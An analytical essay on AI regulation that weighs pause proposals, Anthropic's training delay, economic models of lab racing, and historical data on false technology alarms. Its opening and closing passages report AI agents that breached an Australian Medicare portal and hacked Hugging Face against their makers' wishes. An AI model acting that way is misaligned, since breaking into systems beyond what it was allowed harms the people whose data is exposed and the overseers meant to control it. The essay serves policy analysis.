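Some of the evidence these writers lacked is now available. *Fortune* reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Information Age*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi mentions another case, in which an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

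These are actual harms, so even by Wu's standard they justify some regulation. They also make it harder to dismiss the middle step of Tokson's scenario, in which an AI does something its makers did not want. They are much weaker evidence for the last step, because breaking into a website is very different from overpowering humanity.

In an October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts, Benjamin Todd concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but still predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

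This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of forecasts, but the forecasters mostly underestimated how capable AI would become, which makes powerful AI look nearer. A forecaster can underestimate AI's capabilities and still overestimate its dangers, so these errors do not show that the people who predicted disaster were right.

### The pause that didn't happen

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter urging AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said that labs should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". This standard is closer to the Wingspread Statement than to the weak precautionary principle, because developers would have to show that their systems were safe.

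The labs did not pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the proposal premature in a paper dated 2 June 2026, before the Medicare breach became public. The breach's direct effects were minor and don't overturn their judgment.

The labs' position looks better in hindsight, but that doesn't settle whether a pause was a reasonable bet in 2023. A pause would have delayed progress by at most about six months, though what it would have gained is less clear. Safety researchers could have spent the time studying GPT-4, but not the agents that misbehaved in 2026, because nobody had built them yet. Governments could have used the time to set up testing, if they had chosen to.

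### Six weeks, or three days

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January rather than November, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January. He considered six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

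The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. The effect is small because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime. By this estimate, the delay has very little downside for society but also gains little time.

The benefit therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic does during the six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. This work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

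Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, as a risk to the business. The blog accepts that a delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

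The shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have worried about the sacrifice. But the rise is weak evidence about the cost, because index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks no company can be trusted to restrain itself. Writing after Amodei's first essay, Karpf notes that Amodei was very worried about the pace of AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei compared outside monitoring of AI labs to bank supervision. Karpf objects that bank supervisors get results because the government can impose serious penalties, which a voluntary monitor cannot do.

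Amodei now wants legislation too. He proposes requiring testing, giving evaluators employee-like access inside the companies, and letting regulators block training as well as release. This is close to the licensing that Arbel and colleagues recommended.

The American government has already done something similar, though in a less orderly way. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *Lawfare*, a legal affairs website, called the result a licensing system in practice.

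Customers lost the Anthropic models for 19 days. With the standard for release still secret, nobody outside the government can tell what this achieved.

### Rivals who will not wait

The most common objection to slowing down is that others won't. If one company waits, competitors may take its customers. If American companies wait, Chinese ones may overtake them, and Amodei puts the American lead at only 6 to 12 months. In the rule, e may be small for a restriction on one developer, because others will cause the harm anyway.

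Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that dropping safety rules to win the AI race would trade lasting protection for a temporary advantage, because AI capabilities spread so fast that a lead soon disappears. For example, the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

Abiri also disputes that rules slow innovation much. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty for investors, and Abiri credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Deregulation can even harm national security by making dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, available to hostile groups as well as the country's own army.

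The last point is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on who is ahead. The argument about leads is less convincing, because if rivals are only months behind, a country that slows down loses its lead sooner, and a few months could matter a lot if AI begins to improve itself. The car example is also less convincing, because a few successful companies do not show how many others never started. Abiri's argument works better against abandoning all safety rules than in favour of a long pause.

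Some advocates of a pause accept that one country cannot carry it out alone. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

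This plan is at least consistent, but the delay would do much more harm. If advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths, as assumed earlier, a ten-year delay would result in about 300 million additional deaths, unless less dangerous AI could provide many of the same cures.

### What a common speed limit might achieve

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tried to measure how much the race matters. Gan models three labs from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses top human experts. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes later models less dangerous, so going slower usually helps.

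The labs go too fast for two reasons. The first lab to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize, and each lab bears only a third of the danger it creates. Gan takes the racing speed and the danger from judgments by the AI Futures Project, then calculates what a common rule would do:

| | Three labs race | All follow a common rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the period | 18 months | 69 months |
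| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 4.1% |

The 75% is an assumption, so the table is not a forecast. Gan also tries 25%, and a common rule still helps. Gan's explanation of why labs race is more useful. At full speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the shared danger would fully explain a lab's refusal to wait that month only if the delay reduced the hazard by less than about 0.0075, so the competition to finish first has to explain the rest.

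If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety. This result is discouraging for voluntary delays like Anthropic's. Gan is also sceptical of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

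Any common limit would have to allow for rivals abroad. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month. The regulator also promises to delay no capability by more than a year, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up.

In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, and each halving takes nearly three months even if they use all of the lab's computing power. That work takes about 17 months, which fits within the regulator's 30 months (18 for development at full speed plus the year of delay). If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes more than 34 months and the regulator must break one of the promises.

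Gan shifts the uncertainty from the probability of disaster to the value of the time gained by a delay, because nobody knows how productive safety research is. This is an improvement, since researchers can learn something about that value by doing the research.

Labs may also be able to improve safety somewhat without delaying any capability. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers would lose 11.5% of their services during the period. A lab that did this would not fall behind in developing stronger models, though it might lose customers to a rival that kept serving them. The remaining 51% risk would still be terrible if the starting assumptions are anywhere near right.

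### Asilomar

Scientists have paused promising research before. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The group feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, or genes from cancer viruses, might escape and infect people. Nobody had been hurt, and the likelihood of such infections was unknown.

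The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. Some experiments would require sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976, then relaxed them as experiments suggested the risks were lower than people had feared.

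This case comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions. The probabilities were unknown, the worst outcome was an epidemic, and the initial pause lasted only about seven months. The technique still became useful, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria. No disaster followed, either because the danger was small or because the precautions worked.

The pause is decent evidence that rivals can wait for each other, but Berg's group had advantages that AI regulators lack. The field was small, few companies were involved, and researchers who ignored the guidelines could lose their government grants. AI companies have raised enormous sums from private investors who expect a return. Biologists could also test whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, whereas AI researchers have no comparable test for whether a much more capable model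 would stay under control.

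## Whether past false alarms are evidence against a new warning

Listing examples that favour one side doesn't show how often warnings about technology turn out to be right. A critic of AI regulation could list many fears that never came true, including the epidemic that the scientists behind the Asilomar meeting warned of, and conclude that fears about AI probably won't come true either. Supporters of regulation can list products, such as leaded petrol, that did great damage before governments banned them.

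### Why fears fade

Thierer (2013) states the critics' case most fully, in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*. A technopanic is an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new medium or technology, especially one that young people use. It depends on "threat inflation", or making a danger sound greater than a disinterested analysis would justify.

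Several of Thierer's explanations for technopanics would apply however safe the technology was: people dislike change, newspapers favor bad news, and campaigners raise more money when a problem seems to be growing. One American child-protection organization repeatedly said that online child pornography was a $20 billion-a-year business, but could not produce evidence for the figure. Some companies that sold age-verification software lobbied for laws requiring websites to use it. Politicians, journalists and researchers then repeat each other's claims, in what Thierer calls a fear cycle. In 2006 a bill to block social networking sites in American schools and libraries got 410 votes in the House of Representatives but did not pass the Senate.

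Dickinson cites Thierer's work, and Grady describes a similar idea, a four-stage panic cycle. Grady tells policymakers that "this time is not different". The technology critic Tristan Harris had claimed that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, but Grady points out that newspapers accused bicycles of driving people insane.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the idea of a moral panic to AI. It lists signs that a writer is caught up in the panic, such as religious language about the end of the world, references to *The Terminator* and calls for sweeping controls. Like Cohen's work on moral panics, it adds that calling a reaction a panic does not mean the technology is harmless.

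A fear can fade while the danger remains. Thierer suggests that panics pass because new fears replace old ones, the media lose interest, or people get used to change. None of these would make a dangerous technology safe. Grady concedes that some past risks were real and that society and markets often adapted to reduce them. If so, a fear may have been reasonable and faded because people reduced the risk.

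Thierer worries that repeated panics will lead the public to ignore real threats, as the villagers in the story of the boy who cried wolf ignored him when a wolf did come.

### Six mistaken alarms out of seven

Critics can conclude from past false alarms that a new warning is probably wrong only if they have a fair sample of past warnings, know how many were right, and have reason to think the new case resembles the old ones.

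Suppose that 10% of new technologies are seriously harmful, and that alarm follows 90% of the harmful technologies and 60% of the rest. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 technologies, we would then get:

| | Seriously harmful | Not seriously harmful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 90 | 540 | 630 |
| No alarm | 10 | 360 | 370 |

Of the 630 alarms, 540 are mistaken, or six out of every seven. But a technology that causes alarm has a 90/630, or about 14%, chance of being harmful, compared with 10% for a new technology in general and 3% for one that causes no alarm.

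Frequent false alarms make a new alarm weak evidence of danger, but it would be evidence of safety only if people were more likely to raise the alarm about a harmless technology than about a harmful one. Even if Thierer's explanations fully accounted for the alarm, and 60% of harmful and harmless technologies alike caused it, the probability of harm would stay at 10%. A lawmaker should then ignore the alarm and look for better evidence, but would have no reason to think the technology safer than average.

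Under the rule p × e × H > C, even 14% could be enough to justify an effective and fairly cheap restriction.

Grady's three historical examples are far too few to support a conclusion about warnings in general. If half of all warnings were right, three randomly chosen warnings would all be wrong one time in eight. Grady also picked the examples from earlier tools for creative work rather than at random. Adding comic books and bicycles makes the list longer but no more representative unless someone also looks for warnings that were right.

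### Four out of 88

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to check the critics' examples. They searched for cases that somebody had called over-regulation or a false alarm, and interviewed experts on regulation. They found 88 cases, most of them from a few books and articles, and compared each with current science, giving priority to reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

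A case counted as a false alarm only if it met two conditions:

- regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk;
- later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk.

Only four cases qualified. In a later chapter, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list all 88 with their verdicts, which add up as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
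| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk might increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which prevent botulism |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

This result is embarrassing for the people who compiled the original lists. They had presumably picked their best examples, and the reviewers judged the danger real in almost a third of them. But Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

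Their figure of four depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. If all of those turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or from about 5% of the list to 41%. The standard for declaring something harmless is also very hard to meet. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. A harmless chemical can therefore stay in the unsettled group for decades. As with the strong precautionary principle, the result depends largely on where the burden of proof is placed.

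The review also measures how often regulators overreacted, which is different from how often warnings were wrong. The warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism was mistaken, since large studies found no link, but the review doesn't count it as a false alarm because no government stopped the vaccinations. That is a sensible way to judge regulators, but somebody deciding whether to believe a new warning should count the MMR warning as a mistake.

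### Who decides what was real

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argues that the 2007 review called many risks real without showing that anyone had been harmed or could have been. For example, the reviewers treated as facts some of the pessimistic assumptions that regulators often make to be safe. They also accepted an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Cox argues that even a non-existent risk could count as "real" under such criteria, which might explain why the reviewers found so few false alarms.

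This is a serious objection. Hansen and Tickner admit that their judgments are partly subjective, but say they tried to make them transparent so that others could repeat the exercise. Their list is useful even to someone who rejects half of their judgments.

The four accepted cases are also an odd set of examples for a debate about new technology, because two of them were responses to natural threats. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return on a large scale. In 1976 President Gerald Ford ordered a vaccine for the whole population after swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them.

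The flu programme shows how a false alarm can begin with a reasonable decision. Officials asked for $135 million. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion, so if a vaccine could prevent all the damage from a similar outbreak, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of such an outbreak was above about 3.5%. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control worried that distribution would then take too long. This was a fair worry, because only about half of the available doses had reached anyone in the 1957 pandemic.

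The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme. Critics of precaution and critics of hasty technology could both use the case, because the precaution was itself a medical product that officials gave to millions of healthy people in a hurry.

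Food irradiation, which kills bacteria, is the clearest example of a restriction on a useful technology. American regulators approved no new uses for almost twenty years from the late 1960s, after studies found problems in animals that had eaten irradiated food. Later reviews found the food safe for consumers. The Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating 10% of poultry could save up to $50 million a year.

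### Choosing the cases after the fact

The 88 cases appear in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes on how governments responded to signs of danger. Hansen and Tickner say that every case in the first volume, from 2001, was a missed harm. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms but received no suitable ones.

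These histories are valuable for learning how institutions ignore evidence, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings are right, because the first volume includes only cases in which the warning had proved justified. This is the same selection problem as Grady's, in the opposite direction. Inviting industry to submit cases was a reasonable attempt to fix it, but a poor substitute for searching for them.

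Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, describes a better-designed count. Mazur took 31 public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list that Edward Lawless, another researcher, published in 1977, so Lawless could not have chosen them with later discoveries in mind. Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

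The 58% success rate for these 31 warnings is much higher than the technopanic literature would suggest. But if the 31 cases were a random sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. The sample also includes only warnings that became public controversies, and all of them concerned threats to health, so they provide little evidence about media scares.

Hansen and Tickner also disagree with Mazur about particular cases. They say Mazur treated the warnings about mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG as false alarms, but they class both risks as real. Two careful counts of false alarms can therefore differ even when they cover the same events.

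Mazur looked for signs that might have distinguished the valid warnings early on. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were right more often than those from a government official or a campaign group. Warnings that appeared in isolation were also right more often than those that appeared among many other scares. But hyped warnings were just as likely to be valid as those with routine coverage.

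That last finding makes it hard to identify a false warning by its style. References to *The Terminator* in an article are poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The other signs are imperfect too. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, was not working at a research institution, and her warning followed both a mistaken scare about cranberries and a justified one about thalidomide. Mazur's signs would give mixed results for the warnings about AI, because some come from researchers and others from campaigners, and hardly any appear in isolation.

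### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Supporters of early regulation have two excellent examples in the inventions of Thomas Midgley, an American engineer. Gans recalls that Midgley invented both tetraethyl lead, which stopped car engines from knocking, and Freon, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) that made refrigeration much safer. Tetraethyl lead poisoned people, and Freon damaged the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

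US regulators missed the harm from leaded petrol despite an early warning. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors warned the following year that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, though it wanted further research. The United States did not begin phasing out leaded petrol until the 1970s. The workers' deaths did not prove that the much smaller doses in exhaust were dangerous, but lead was already a known poison and almost everyone is exposed to exhaust.

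Governments responded much faster to the warning about CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. The United States banned them in most aerosol sprays in 1978, before anyone had discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Scientists reported the hole in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

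Gans uses Midgley's inventions to introduce Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's claim that new technologies more often than not caused harm of this kind. The inventions illustrate the claim but cannot establish it, since people remember them because they went wrong.

Advocates of AI regulation often argue similarly that Congress acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* objects that this assumes early regulation would have improved social media, when people still disagree about what would count as an improvement. The objection is a good one because a missed harm is evidence about H but not about e. For leaded petrol, e is easy to estimate because removing lead from the fuel also removes it from the exhaust.

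### When the warning works

According to a UN estimate in a presentation from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), action on CFCs since 1987 has prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Someone who counted only actual victims would miss these prevented cases and might decide that the warning had been exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner found that critics had cited ozone depletion as a false alarm in a 1994 book.

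Suppose 40 out of 100 warnings are right, and governments act in time to prevent half of the predicted disasters. A historian who counts disasters will find 20 and conclude that only 20% of the warnings were right. If governments get better at prevention, the people who warned them will appear less reliable.

A failed prediction is not always a sign that a precaution worked. We know the ozone warning was right because scientists measured the ozone loss and worked out the chemistry behind it. Nobody has comparable evidence that the Comics Code prevented harm. Someone who says a precaution worked should be able to point to the danger it removed, or at least to a place that suffered because it did not take the precaution.

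Extinction is a harder case, because nobody would survive to record that a warning had been right. If each of ten technologies carried a 5% risk of extinction, humanity would get through all ten about 60% of the time, and the survivors would have a record of ten warnings that had apparently come to nothing. Philosophers disagree about how much our own survival can tell us about such risks, but any historian would count zero extinctions whether the risks had been large or small.

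History can still provide some indirect evidence. A technology capable of killing everyone would probably cause smaller disasters or narrow escapes more often than extinction, and people can record those. A long period without near misses should therefore be somewhat reassuring, but less so when the technology is changing quickly, because older, weaker versions may not have been capable of such a disaster.

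### What a better record would contain

The existing counts all start from a warning, a scare or a known harm. To estimate how much an alarm should change our minds, researchers would also need to know about technologies that caused no alarm. A better dataset would include:

- every major new technology in a field over a set period, or a random sample, chosen before anyone looked at the outcomes;
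- each warning in its original words, with its date, its source and the evidence available then;
- what governments, companies and users did in response, so that analysts could separate mistaken warnings from successful prevention;
- verdicts from several judges who applied rules fixed in advance and gave probabilities instead of forcing each case into "real" or "false";
- the size of the harm and of the benefits lost, since one leaded petrol could outweigh a great many needless worries about bicycles.

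Comparing places that responded differently to the same technology, as countries did to thalidomide, would be especially useful. These comparisons get harder as technologies spread faster and companies release them everywhere at once.

Even with this dataset, lawmakers would have to decide which past technologies a new one resembles. Doctors face the same problem when they interpret a test. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever should be compared with other people who have those symptoms, not with the general public, because the disease is much more common among them.

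The choice of comparison can matter more than the alarm itself. If 2% of new media but 30% of new industrial chemicals were seriously harmful, then with the same invented alarm rates of 90% and 60%, an alarm about a new medium would be right about 3% of the time, and an alarm about a new chemical about 39% of the time. Grady compares generative AI with books, records and films, which is reasonable for a system that writes stories but much less so for an agent that can break into a government data portal. For that agent, tests of what it can do and records of how it has behaved are better evidence than a newspaper's past alarm about bicycles.
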